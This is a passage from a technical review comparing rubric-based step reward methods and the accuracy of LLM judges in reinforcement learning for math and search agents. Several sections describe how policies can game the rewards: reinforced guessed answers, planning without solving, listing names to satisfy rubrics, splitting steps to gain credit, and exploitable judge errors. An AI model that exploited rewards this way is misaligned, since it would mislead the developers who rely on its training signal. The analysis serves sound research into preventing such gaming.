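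Zhang and colleagues prevent this by centering each item first. From each verdict, they subtract the item's average over the turns in the group to which it applies:

$$r_{i,k} = \sum_m \left(J_{i,k,m} - \mu_{i,k,m}\right)$$

Here J is the verdict on item m for turn k of rollout i, and μ is that average. If 20% of the answering turns in a group meet an "assess" item, an answer gets +0.8 for meeting it and −0.2 for missing it. The training program then normalizes the totals within the group. If every item applied to every turn, the centering would make no difference, because normalization subtracts the mean anyway.

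Zhang and colleagues tested how much the grouping contributes by combining it with process rewards for whole rollouts. This helped only a little, while combining it with rewards for individual turns helped substantially. They conclude that grouping is useful only when the rewards are also assigned to the right steps. However, they report no results for step rewards with ordinary grouping, so how much the grouping itself contributes remains unknown.

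Feng and colleagues developed this kind of grouping for agents that often return to the same state, such as a page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, compares the actions that different rollouts took from an identical state, even if they reached it at different turns. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that the actions in such a group often follow different histories, which biases the comparison. For example, a FaithMed model that has already ruled out one diagnosis may need to use the same evidence differently from a model that hasn't.

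He et al. found that when steps must also have matching histories to be compared, few have matches and the groups are small, which makes the advantages noisy. They therefore put each step in several nested groups, from steps that share only its current state to steps that also share more of its history, and average the advantages across groups, giving closer matches more weight.

A step with no match is a problem for all of these methods because, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it gets no learning signal from the comparison. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for search agents, looks first for steps with identical knowledge, then for steps with the same number of known claims, and finally compares the step with all others for the same question. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent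 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls back directly to the whole group of rollouts when it finds no match. These fallbacks give more steps a reward but bring back comparisons between unlike steps.

Context grouping would be hard to apply to written mathematics. A step's context is the problem and all the text before it, and two rollouts rarely share that text beyond the opening, so exact matching would cover little more than the first step. Fuzzy matching could pair two solutions that differ only in a missing 2, even though that difference changes what the next step should be.

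### Rewards from later steps

SRaR gives a token only the reward of its own step. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* instead adds up the rewards of the token's own step and all later ones. It also normalizes scores across every step of every rollout in the group. This avoids matching steps by number, but a kind of step that usually scores well, such as restating the problem, will usually be above average.

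To isolate the effect of adding later rewards, suppose half the rollouts solve the problem in three steps and the other half lose the 2. Suppose also that the normalized reward is 0 for the multiplication step and +1 or −1 for each of the other two.

| Step | Correct rollout, own step only | Correct rollout, own and later steps | Flawed rollout, own step only | Flawed rollout, own and later steps |
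|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2. Expand | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3. Conclude | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

With later rewards included, the multiplication in the flawed rollout gets −2 even though it is correct. The +2 it gets in correct rollouts cancels this only over many samples, as with an outcome reward.

Counting later rewards toward a step helps when the step's value only becomes clear afterwards. Suppose a rollout solves for x and y separately and then makes mistakes in the long calculation this requires. If no rubric item covers the choice of method, SRaR's step reward can penalize the mistakes but not the choice that made them likely. When later rewards count, the agent that reads only the first page of a contact list receives some of the penalty for the missed payment at the turn where it stopped reading, even if the judge found no fault there.

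Summing step rewards can also distort what the policy learns. Cheng and colleagues point out that the possible total grows with the number of steps. In one solution they show, three planning steps score well, but several of the later calculations are wrong. Summing the rewards made the planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. In their experiments with a process reward model, summing made training collapse almost from the start.

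Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with the lowest reward from the current step onwards, and give no credit to steps after the worst one. If three steps score 0.5, −0.8 and −0.1, their credits are −0.8, −0.8 and 0, before any baseline. This keeps long solutions from accumulating reward, but the sound first step gets the same penalty as the mistake. They accept this because the early steps led the model to the worst one. That is reasonable when an early step chose a bad method, but less so when the early step was a correct multiplication and the model slipped afterwards.

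The more basic difficulty is that one rollout follows only one of the ways a solution could have continued. GiGPO gives distant rewards less weight but still takes them from a single continuation. In a WebShop example from Chen, Zhou and colleagues, the task asks for a product in the color Zest and size 5X, and the agent has selected only the color. One rollout then selects the size but fails later, while another selects Zest again and eventually succeeds. GiGPO therefore rates the useless second click on Zest above the necessary click on the size.

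Their method, ConCal, corrects this by blending in the results of other rollouts that took the same action from the same state and reached the same next state. In the example, it ranks selecting the size above repeating the color. On WebShop, its rankings of action pairs agreed with those from separate held-out continuations 81.8% of the time, up from 74.5% without the correction. On ALFWorld, agreement rose only from 58.8% to 61.2%, so even the improved ranking was often unreliable.

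ConCal needs no extra rollouts, but its rollouts must pass through the same states. Written solutions rarely do, so a version for math would probably have to generate several continuations from each step. SRaR avoids this extra generation by using the outcome advantage to account for a step's later consequences.

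## Combining step rewards with the reward for the final answer

A policy can collect step rewards without solving the problem, so most step-wise methods also reward the final answer. How they combine the two rewards determines how they credit a wrong step in a solution with the right answer, or a correct step in a solution with the wrong one.

### Adding the two rewards

SRaR normalizes the outcome reward and the step rewards separately, then adds them. A token in step k of rollout i gets

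$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \bar d_{k,i}$$

Here r_i is weighted 90% on whether the answer is correct and 10% on the format. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r_i in the group, and the last term is the step's normalized reward. Nearly all rollouts follow the step format, so the first term depends mostly on whether the answer is correct.

Suppose four answers in a group of eight are right, so the outcome advantage is +1 for those four and −1 for the others. The table shows the total a step receives when a single rubric item decides its step reward.

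| Step and final answer | All 8 rollouts get the step right | 7 of 8 get it right | 2 of 8 get it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, right answer | +1 | +1.38 | +2.73 |
| Wrong step, right answer | (none) | −1.65 | +0.42 |
| Correct step, wrong answer | −1 | −0.62 | +0.73 |
| Wrong step, wrong answer | (none) | −3.65 | −1.58 |

When seven of the eight rollouts get the step right, the eighth gets a step reward of −2.65. Its total for that step is −1.65 even if its final answer is right, so training discourages the mistake. But when all eight get the step right, the step reward is 0, and the step's total is −1 in every rollout with a wrong final answer, just as it would be without a rubric.

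In the last column, the correct step in a failed solution finally gets a positive total, but so does the wrong step in a successful one. This is no accident of the numbers. Let p be the share of the group that gets the step right and q the share that reaches the right answer. The totals for a correct step in a failed rollout and for a wrong step in a successful rollout are, in that order,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

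Both are positive when p + q is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. So at any such step, SRaR's sum can reward correct work in failed rollouts or penalize mistakes in successful ones, but not both.

On easy problems p + q is usually above 1, so correct steps in failed solutions keep a penalty. This penalty is mostly noise, since the same steps get credit in successful rollouts. Hard problems are more worrying, because the protection against miracle steps is weakest where a policy has the strongest incentive to guess. Suppose only one rollout in eight reaches the right answer, by jumping to a memorized value, and two of the eight do the derivation properly. The jump gets +2.65 from the outcome and −0.58 from the rubric, so training still reinforces it with +2.07.

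Giving the step reward more weight would help. If half the answers are right and the step reward counts double, both signs are correct for any step that between 20% and 80% of the group gets right. However, the judge's errors would also count double.

Addition has one clear benefit when every rollout in a group fails the problem. The outcome advantage is then 0 for all of them, but the step rewards still separate better attempts from worse ones. It is unclear whether SRaR uses this. It adopts DAPO's training settings, which originally discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but the algorithm that Xie and colleagues print doesn't include such a filter.

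### What separate normalization protects

Xie and colleagues correctly note that rubric noise never enters the outcome baseline. But their conclusion that "no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric" doesn't follow, because a token's total advantage is a sum that rises one for one with the step reward.

Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, and all eight rollouts miss a certain rubric item, but the judge mistakenly passes it for one wrong-answer rollout. Suppose also that the judge ties the item to step 2 in every rollout and that nothing else differs at that step. In SRaR, step 2 of the wrongly passed rollout gets +2.65 for the item and −1 for the wrong answer. The total of +1.65 is more than the +1 an ordinary step gets in a right-answer rollout. Step 2 in each of the other seven rollouts loses 0.38.

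Now suppose the training program instead adds the answer reward (1 or 0) and the rubric score into a single reward. If every rollout has a rubric score of 0.5 and the error adds 0.2 to the lucky rollout's score, that rollout's advantage rises from −1 to −0.68. The advantage of the other wrong-answer rollouts falls to −1.10, and that of the right-answer rollouts falls to +0.99.

Separating the rewards confines a judge's error to one step number, while merging them spreads it over every token in the group. But within that step the error is far larger, because normalization scales a lone difference up to the maximum. SRaR's reward turned the wrong answer's advantage positive, which the merged reward never did. Xie and colleagues can fairly claim that a judge's error can't change the outcome part of any response's advantage, and that in a group of eight the step part can't exceed 2.65.

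To test the effect of keeping the answer and rubric rewards separate, they trained Qwen3-8B on a variant that combines the two into a single number, as RaR does. This variant assigns that number to the tokens of steps that received rubric scores.

| Benchmark | Merged (%) | Separate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.60 | 61.15 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.67 | 49.06 |
| AMC 2023 | 93.28 | 92.73 |
| MATH500 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
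| Minerva Math | 64.71 | 64.71 |
| OlympiadBench | 70.47 | 73.15 |
| Average | 72.06 | 72.53 |

The merged variant did better on three benchmarks, tied on one and did worse on two. Xie and colleagues cite the 2.4-point gap on AIME 2025 as a sign that separation matters on harder problems, but the merged variant was ahead on the comparable AIME 2024. The step format alone moved single benchmarks by up to 3 points in either direction, so a 0.47-point difference in the average is no evidence of a benefit.

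RaR averaged 68.96%, so the merged variant keeps 3.10 points of SRaR's 3.57-point lead over RaR. Xie and colleagues don't say how the variant divides its merged reward among the judged steps. If every step gets the same amount, training doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response, and most of the lead must come from something else.

### What the unbiasedness proof shows

Xie and colleagues also prove that SRaR's gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient of the objective on average. The proof uses the standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled token. Strictly, the group means used as baselines do depend on that token, because they include the rollout it belongs to, but the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a group of n rollouts.

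The objective in this proof is the expected sum of outcome and rubric rewards, not accuracy. Take the earlier problem, with x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and suppose all eight rollouts correctly find that xy + 1/(xy) is 10. Seven multiply the equations and one eliminates y. The outcome advantage is 0 for all of them. If the judge marks the eighth rollout as missing the rubric item for multiplication and ties that miss to its first step, the step gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then makes elimination rarer, although it is a sound method. This change serves the combined objective but isn't needed for accuracy.

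The proof also has a gap, because its objective has one reward for the whole response while its estimate has a different reward at each token, and the standard theorem doesn't cover that combination. To follow the gradient of a response's total reward, an update has to credit each token with everything its choice affects, including the rewards of later steps, which SRaR leaves out.

### Sharing out a fixed total

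DRACO takes the advantage that a rollout already has and moves it between the steps. GRPO computes that advantage, A, from a rubric reward: the number of passed items minus the number of failed ones, divided by their sum. Each step's quality score Q_j, the share of passes among the items that cite it, determines its weight:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0\\ 1-Q_j & \text{if } A < 0\end{cases}$$

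A rollout with a positive advantage thus passes most of its credit to its good steps, and one with a negative advantage passes most of its penalty to its bad steps. If step j has n_j tokens and all the steps together have N, each token in step j gets

$$a_j = A\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the rule with two steps of two and four tokens and an advantage of 1. GRPO would give each of the six tokens 1, for a total of 6. If the steps have equal weights, DRACO gives each step a total of 3, which is 1.5 per token in the short step and 0.75 in the long one. If the short step has half the weight of the long one, their totals are 2 and 4, so every token gets 1, as under GRPO.

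The advantages of all tokens in the steps always sum to A × N, as under GRPO. A step's total depends only on its weight, so adding words to the step doesn't increase it. No weight is negative, so a step's advantage never has the opposite sign to A, and a mistaken judge can't turn credit for a good rollout into a penalty on one of its steps. These guarantees apply only to the multipliers. The resulting change in the model also depends on the gradients of the tokens that receive the credit.

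For example, the real rollout from the section on step attribution passed two items and failed three, for a reward of −0.2. Its advantage was still positive because the rest of its group did worse. Steps 1 and 2, with perfect quality scores, each get 23% of the total credit. Steps 4 and 6, which failed two of the three items that cited them, each get 8%. DRACO therefore still reinforces the two steps with the worst record, but less strongly.

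If the same rollout had been in a stronger group with the same rubric items, its advantage would have been negative. Steps 1 and 2 would receive none of the penalty, and steps 4 and 6 would each receive about a quarter of it. DRACO can spare a good step in a poor rollout from the penalty but can't reward it. CoCA gives each item a budget with its own sign, so it can reward some tokens and penalize others in the same response.

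Like SRaR, DRACO can penalize a step that every rollout gets right. The training program drops any item that no rollout in the group failed, so that item can't protect the step from a penalty. If no other item cites the step, it gets the average quality score of the cited steps, and in a rollout with a negative advantage it usually takes part of the penalty. When the remaining items clear a step, its penalty moves to other steps. If a rollout has four steps of equal length and the items clear three of them, the fourth takes four times the usual penalty per token. Short steps magnify the effect because the reward or penalty is spread over fewer tokens. In a 1,000-token rollout with ten equally good turns, a five-token turn gets 20 times the usual amount per token. Clipping doesn't limit this in practice, since Gandhi and colleagues update the policy only once on each batch.

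The protection also fails for some omissions. If an agent's only failures are things it never did, and the judge cites no step for them, every cited step has a perfect score. If the rollout also has a negative advantage, all the weights are zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the program falls back on ordinary GRPO, which gives every step the same penalty even though the judge found no fault with any of them.

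The number of steps affects how credit is shared, even though their length doesn't. Two equally good steps get half of the credit each. If the agent does the work of one of them in two turns, and both pass, there are three equal weights, so the divided work gets two thirds. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the shares change with the division into steps, but say the policy can't exploit this because the environment fixes the boundaries. But the agent decides how much to put in each block of code. The fixed total limits the gain, since extra credit for the divided work comes from other steps in the same rollout. In a rollout with a negative advantage, dividing faulty work gives that work more of the penalty.

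DRACO has no outcome reward. Gandhi and colleagues designed it for tasks where no program can check success, so a rollout with a positive advantage met more of its rubric than its group did but may still have failed the task. The same rule could distribute an outcome advantage instead. In a wrong-answer solution, a step that passed every remaining item citing it could then get 0 in place of −1. Problems that the whole group fails would again provide no signal, because there would be no advantage to distribute.

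### Step scores that add up to the outcome

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train the scorer itself to respect the final answer. Their agents answer questions that require several searches, such as the year in which the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor was founded. At each step, a rubric model writes three criteria for the action the agent has just taken and scores it from −1 to 1 on each. The average is the step score s_t. The final reward R is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and the rubric model learns by reducing

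$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

averaged over the rollouts in a batch. The step scores of a successful rollout should therefore add up to 1 and those of a failed one to 0. Nobody has to label individual steps during this phase, although GPT-5.4 writes example rubrics and scores for an initial round of supervised training. A further penalty keeps the wording of the rubrics close to that round. Without it, the model could fit the sums while its criteria degenerated into meaningless text.

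The policy trains on the outcome reward alone for the first few epochs, which gives the rubric model time to adapt to its rollouts. After that, each action gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus the average of that sum for actions in a similar position:

$$A_t = \alpha\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}s_k - \bar G_{b(t)}\Big)$$

Here α is a scaling constant. The bar denotes an average over the batch, computed separately for all first searches, all second searches and so on, with another average for final actions.

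The constraint on the sum prevents a policy from accumulating reward by taking more steps, which is a danger when a method adds up step rewards. If the scores add up exactly to the final reward R, the sum from step t onwards equals R minus the scores of the steps before t, so it doesn't depend on the score of step t itself. The first action therefore gets the final reward whatever its rubric score, and earlier scores act as a baseline for later actions. In this ideal case, the rubric can hardly pull the policy away from accuracy, but it also can't reward a good first search in a failed rollout. A later action in a failed rollout gets a positive amount only if the steps before it had low scores.

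The constraint ties only the sum of the step scores to the outcome, so it also leaves open how to divide credit among the steps. Three steps of a successful rollout can score 1/3 each, or 0, 0 and 1, and fit the constraint equally well. Tian and colleagues name this as a limitation.

The constraint also doesn't solve the paper's motivating example, which contrasts an agent that guesses the right year, 1755, with one that looks up the university and then its founding date. If the guesser answers without searching, its only action must get a reward of 1. The careful agent has to spread the same total over three actions. If each gets 1/3, the average reward for final actions in a batch of just these two rollouts is 2/3, so the guess gets a positive advantage and the careful answer a negative one.

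Real scores won't fit the sums exactly, so they probably have some influence of their own. ARCO had the highest exact-match accuracy on three sets of questions with each of two small policies. It beat the next-best method by 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500, using the checkpoint from each run that did best on development questions. On HotpotQA, one of the three sets, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.8% when the rubric model scored actions without writing criteria first. The rubric model's size made almost no difference. Versions with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters both reached 42.8%, and one with 8 billion reached 42.0%. This is consistent with the scores serving mostly as a baseline, but it could also mean that judging searches is easy. Neither test isolates the effect of the constraint on the sum.

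### Counting rubric items only in some responses

Another option is to count the rubric only for some outcomes. Two methods do this under opposite conditions. Both give one score to the whole response, but the same conditions could apply to step rewards.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a rubric into factual items, which check intermediate and final results, and process items, which check the reasoning. Its method, RGR-GRPO, gives the full reward of 1 to any response that meets every factual item, regardless of how the judge scores its reasoning. Any other response gets the weighted fraction of all items, both factual and process, that it meets. The aim is to avoid penalizing a correct solution that takes a different route from the reference answer.

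The rule protects other methods only if the factual items are results that every route must contain. Suppose the rubric for the earlier problem has four items of equal weight. The factual items are that the product is 12 and that the final value is 10, and the process items are multiplying the equations and expanding the product. A response that eliminates y and correctly finds 10 never mentions a product of 12, so it fails a factual item as well as both process items and gets 0.25. A response that multiplies and expands correctly but makes a mistake in the subtraction and answers 9 gets 0.75.

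The rule also can't penalize unsound reasoning when the facts are right. A response that states both 12 and 10 with no valid working gets the full reward. But the rule does credit partial progress in failed responses, so a group in which every rollout fails can still produce a learning signal.

Process items seem to contribute little. Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training on final answers alone gave 52.3%, factual items 53.5%, and all items 53.7%. Their full method also shows the policy the items its best response failed, has it rewrite that response, and trains on the result. With that addition, factual items gave 55.2% and all items 55.8%. Most of the benefit of the rubric reward therefore comes from checking intermediate results, perhaps because a process item can't affect a response whose facts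 are all correct.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, do the reverse and count the rubric only when the final answer is right. They train models to answer questions over about 128,000 tokens of documents, where each answer requires a chain of eight facts. The rubric items are the names of the people, places and things along the chain, and a response meets an item by mentioning the name. Rewarding this in every response would invite the policy to list names from the documents without reasoning about them. They therefore use

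$$r = \begin{cases} 0.7 + 0.3\,r_{\text{rubric}} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where r_rubric is the share of names that the response mentions, divided by the highest share in its group.

A wrong answer can therefore never outrank a right one. If the best response in a group mentions all eight names, a right answer that mentions four gets 0.85, and a wrong answer that lists all eight gets 0. Listing names can still raise the reward of a response that happens to be right, but only by up to 0.3. A wrong answer can also have a small indirect effect, because if it mentions more of the names than any right answer does, it lowers the rubric score of every right answer.

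That cap of 0.3 limits the reward but not the advantage. Suppose all eight answers are right, but seven responses mention every name and one mentions only half. The seven get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.85. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every token of the lower-scoring response gets an advantage of −2.65, even though its answer is correct. If the policy always solves a problem, training on it depends entirely on how many names each response mentions. The rule also gives no training signal when the whole group fails, because every reward is 0, so the rubric can't help on the hardest questions.

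Lin and colleagues compared this reward with answer-only GRPO on the same training questions. Averaged over five benchmarks, it raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.9% to 43.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 62.3% to 63.7% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The smallest model gained far more than the other two, but answer-only training had improved it by only 0.4 points. The comparison supports giving rubric rewards to steps in correct answers, but it doesn't show that withholding them from wrong answers is better than giving them in all answers.

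A step-wise method could adopt either condition. Using step rewards only in right-answer solutions would address the wrong steps that an outcome reward reinforces there, which made up 18.2% of the total in Xie and colleagues' count. Using them only in wrong-answer solutions would address the correct steps, which made up 49.9% of the steps in those solutions.

### Averaging the two rewards

AutoRubric uses the simplest combination, a weighted average for the whole response:

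$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}}$$

The answer reward is 1 or 0, and the rubric reward is the share of checkpoints that the response meets. If λ is above 0.5, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, because a right answer gets at least λ and a wrong answer gets at most 1 − λ. If λ is below 0.5, a wrong answer that meets every checkpoint can score higher than a right answer that meets none.

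Even with a high λ, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage, which LongTraceRL's rule prevents. Suppose λ is 0.7 and a group has eight rollouts. One meets every checkpoint and answers correctly, another meets every checkpoint but makes an error in its last line, and the other six get no reward. The rewards are 1, 0.3 and six zeros, with a mean of 0.16. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, the second rollout's advantage is about +0.41. That seems right for the sound steps, but the erroneous last line also gets +0.41, because the same advantage applies to every token in the rollout.

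The average still improved how well answers matched their reasoning. When Jia and colleagues counted only right answers that agreed with the reasoning before them, answer-only training scored 47.1%, against the 53.2% already reported for AutoRubric. The gap was much smaller when they counted all right answers, at 53.75% against 55.26%. When they applied rubrics to only 20% or 40% of the training problems, both measures rose with coverage, and the stricter one rose more. The rubric reward made each training step take about 40% longer.

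These designs differ most in how they treat a good step when the final answer is wrong or, in DRACO, when the rollout does worse than its group.

| Design | What receives the reward | Can a good step in a failed response get a positive amount? |
|---|---|---|
| SRaR: addition | Each step | Yes, if few enough rollouts in the group got the step right |
| DRACO: redistribution | Each step | No, but its penalty can fall to zero |
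| ARCO: scores that sum to the outcome | Each step | Only after steps with low scores, if the sums fit exactly |
| RGR-GRPO: full reward for correct facts | Whole response | Yes, along with every other step in the response |
| LongTraceRL: rubric counts in right answers only | Whole response | No |
| AutoRubric: weighted average | Whole response | Yes, along with every other step in the response |

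## How accurate the judge is and how accurate it needs to be

A step reward depends on two decisions by the judge: whether the response meets a rubric item, and which step the item refers to. A judge can be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers also measure whether the judge gives the same answer when it rereads a response, which is easier to test but is weaker evidence of accuracy.

### SRaR's judge against two annotators

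Xie and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, the judge they used in training, on 100 rollouts, ten from each of ten checkpoints. Two of the researchers annotated the same 664 rubric items, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on 89.3%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall shares of "met" and "not met" but assigned those labels at random. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Xie and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, which implies that chance would produce about 55% agreement.

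Neither number separates false passes, where the judge marks an unmet item as met, from false fails, where it marks a met item as unmet. For a PITFALL item, a false pass penalizes a mistake the response never made. The two sides disagreed on about 71 items, but the published figures don't include how many were errors of each kind. The kappa and the published pass rates suggest that about a third of the items were met. If the disagreements split evenly, the judge wrongly passed roughly 8% of the unmet items and wrongly failed roughly 16% of the met ones.

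The figures aren't broken down by type of item either, which matters most for PITFALLs. In these 100 rollouts, 2.5% of the PITFALL items were triggered when the answer was right and 24.2% when it was wrong. A judge that never reported a mistake would therefore match at least three quarters of those verdicts. So the judge could perform poorly on PITFALLs despite an overall agreement of 89.3%, and SRaR attaches its heaviest penalty to these items.

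Xie and colleagues treat the gap between right and wrong answers as a sign that the verdicts reflect the quality of the reasoning. But part of the gap comes from the rubric design. In both rubrics they print, the last SUGGEST item includes the final value, so a solution with a wrong answer automatically fails that item. The judge also sees the final answer and may grade the earlier steps more leniently when it is right.

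Some of the 80.7% agreement on steps, which is measured only on items where both sides named a step, is also due to chance. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 5.2 steps per solution on the training problems, so a random guess would be right about a fifth of the time, or somewhat more because the number of steps varies. The judge closes about three quarters of the gap between that rate and perfect agreement. With two steps per solution, a random guess would be right half the time, and the same 80.7% would close only 61% of the gap. Rubric items and solution steps also tend to follow the same order, so a judge that ignored the content and matched items to steps in order would probably beat a random guess.

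Counting the other items would lower the figure. If only one side named a step for one item in ten, agreement across all items where at least one side named a step would be about 73%.

SRaR needs the judge to get both decisions right. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge matches the annotators on both for about 72% of items (0.893 × 0.807). The true figure is probably a little higher, because confusing items tend to cause both errors, but it can't exceed 80.7% if both rates apply to the same items.

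Even a modest error rate affects many comparisons because each one involves a group of rollouts. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 10.7%, the judge would get all eight verdicts on an item right only 40% of the time. But errors probably cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on rollouts for the same problem, although the problem's shared difficulty may explain part of it. Clustering helps SRaR because subtracting the group's mean removes an error if the judge makes the same one on all eight rollouts.

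### Why consistency is not accuracy

Xie and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each of ten rollouts. Across runs, its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983 and its step numbers at 0.997. They reasonably conclude that randomness in the judge can't explain the difference between RaR and SRaR.

These rates also show that most of the judge's disagreements with the annotators are systematic, meaning that they recur from run to run. The judge differs from the annotators on 10.7% of verdicts and 19.3% of steps. If its verdict errors were random, two runs would agree on only about 81% of verdicts. At the observed consistency rate of 0.983, taking the majority of many runs would change at most 1.7% of verdicts and at most 0.3% of step numbers.

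Agreement between different judges has a similar weakness. Gandhi and colleagues checked whether DRACO's policy, Qwen3.6-27B, could replace GPT-5.4 as the judge. They sent GPT-5.4's scoring prompts from a training run to the policy's checkpoints, which gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 in 89.4% of 60,689 cases. A judge that passed every item would have agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72.0% of cases. The policy passed 30.4% of the items that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed.

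That 89.4% is almost identical to the agreement between SRaR's judge and its annotators, but it measures agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than with human annotators. Gandhi and colleagues state that the comparison measures agreement, not correctness. They add that a consistent judge "can still be systematically wrong" and that their experiments can't detect this.

Language models also share mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel gave only about as much information as two independent votes. If two judges misread the same kind of argument, their agreement is no evidence that the argument is sound.

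Zhu and colleagues found that two judges can differ on the scores but agree on the ranking. They trained CoCA with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, then had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rescore the same test responses. Changing the judge alone raised the untrained model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 41.9% to 52.1%. CoCA still came first on every benchmark, though its average lead over RaR fell from 4.2 points to 3.4. A general difference in strictness matters little in training, because GRPO compares responses that the same judge has scored. But rescoring can't reveal a preference that both judges share.

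Human annotators also make mistakes, which limits how accurately one can measure a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, are wrong. If SRaR's annotators made independent errors on 5% of verdicts, an observed agreement of 89.3% would correspond to a judge error rate of about 6%, not 10.7%. Researchers usually address this by measuring how often two people agree when they work separately, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other. Xie and colleagues had two annotators but don't report how often they agreed. They also don't report testing the judge on a benchmark with independent labels, such as ProcessBench, which requires finding the earliest error.

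### What wrong verdicts do to the reward

Suppose z is 1 if a response meets a rubric item and 0 if it doesn't. Let FP be the probability that the judge passes an unmet item, and FN the probability that it fails a met one. The expected verdict is then

$$\mathrm{FP} + (1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN})\,z$$

The first term is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The second term is the true difference between rollouts, multiplied by 1 − FP − FN. Gupta and Joshi give this result for checks of final answers, and it also holds for a single rubric item. The verdicts are perfect when this factor is 1, carry no information when it is 0, and push training in the wrong direction when it is negative.

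When the judge and the annotators pass the same share of items, kappa equals 1 − FP − FN, the fraction of the signal that the judge preserves. For SRaR's judge, this would be about 76%. It would be about 85% if all the judge's disagreements with the annotators were false passes, and about 72% if all were false fails.

The table applies the formula to published error rates. The last column also multiplies the result by 80.7% to show how much of an item's signal would reach the right step if each judge were as good at naming steps as SRaR's judge.

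| Judge, and what it was compared with | False passes (%) | False fails (%) | Signal preserved (%) | Signal at the right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRaR's judge, two annotators (estimated) | 8 | 16 | 76 | 61 |
| DRACO's policy as judge, GPT-5.4 | 30.4 | 1.3 | 68 | 55 |
| Weak judge on medical rubrics, panel of leading models | 10.3 | 6.8 | 83 | 67 |
| The same judge on science rubrics | 19.8 | 4.4 | 76 | 61 |
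| Language model checking answers on MATH-500 | 33.6 | 16.2 | 50 | 41 |

The last three pairs of error rates come from Gupta and Joshi. They also cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. The average of a judge's accuracy on met items and its accuracy on unmet ones ranged from 56% to 85%, which corresponds to preserving between 11% and 70% of the signal. A judge can therefore have a low overall error rate and still be nearly useless on difficult items. In another test they describe, a model that checked solutions without a reference answer rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Step rewards also have the most to add on hard problems, because most or all of the responses in a group may reach the wrong answer.

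SRaR also divides by the standard deviation, which increases the share of reward lost to judge errors in uneven groups. With false passes at 8% and false fails at 16%, an item that half the group meets keeps about 78% of its normal reward. If seven of eight rollouts meet the item, the one that doesn't should get −2.65, but on average it gets about −1.66, or 63% of that. This is because the judge often fails one of the other seven and sometimes passes the one that should fail.

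Because normalization puts every step's rewards on the same scale, it also prevents noise from shrinking along with the signal. A judge that flipped a coin for every verdict would produce step rewards about as large as a perfect judge's. In the half-and-half example, about 40% of the average squared reward comes from the judge's errors.

How much judge error training can tolerate depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. In one experiment, researchers flipped the reward for 40% of the questions, which by the formula leaves only 20% of the signal. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though the formula leaves 40% of the signal at that rate and predicts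 only slower learning.

The harm from judging errors also depends on whether they affect a whole group or a single response. In a coding experiment, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The second case is closer to a rubric judge that misreads one solution, and a 10% flip rate preserves 80% of the signal, slightly more than the estimate for SRaR's judge. However, all of these experiments corrupted the policy's only reward. SRaR also uses an outcome reward that the judge doesn't affect, so its policy should withstand noisier verdicts.

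### What wrong steps do to the reward

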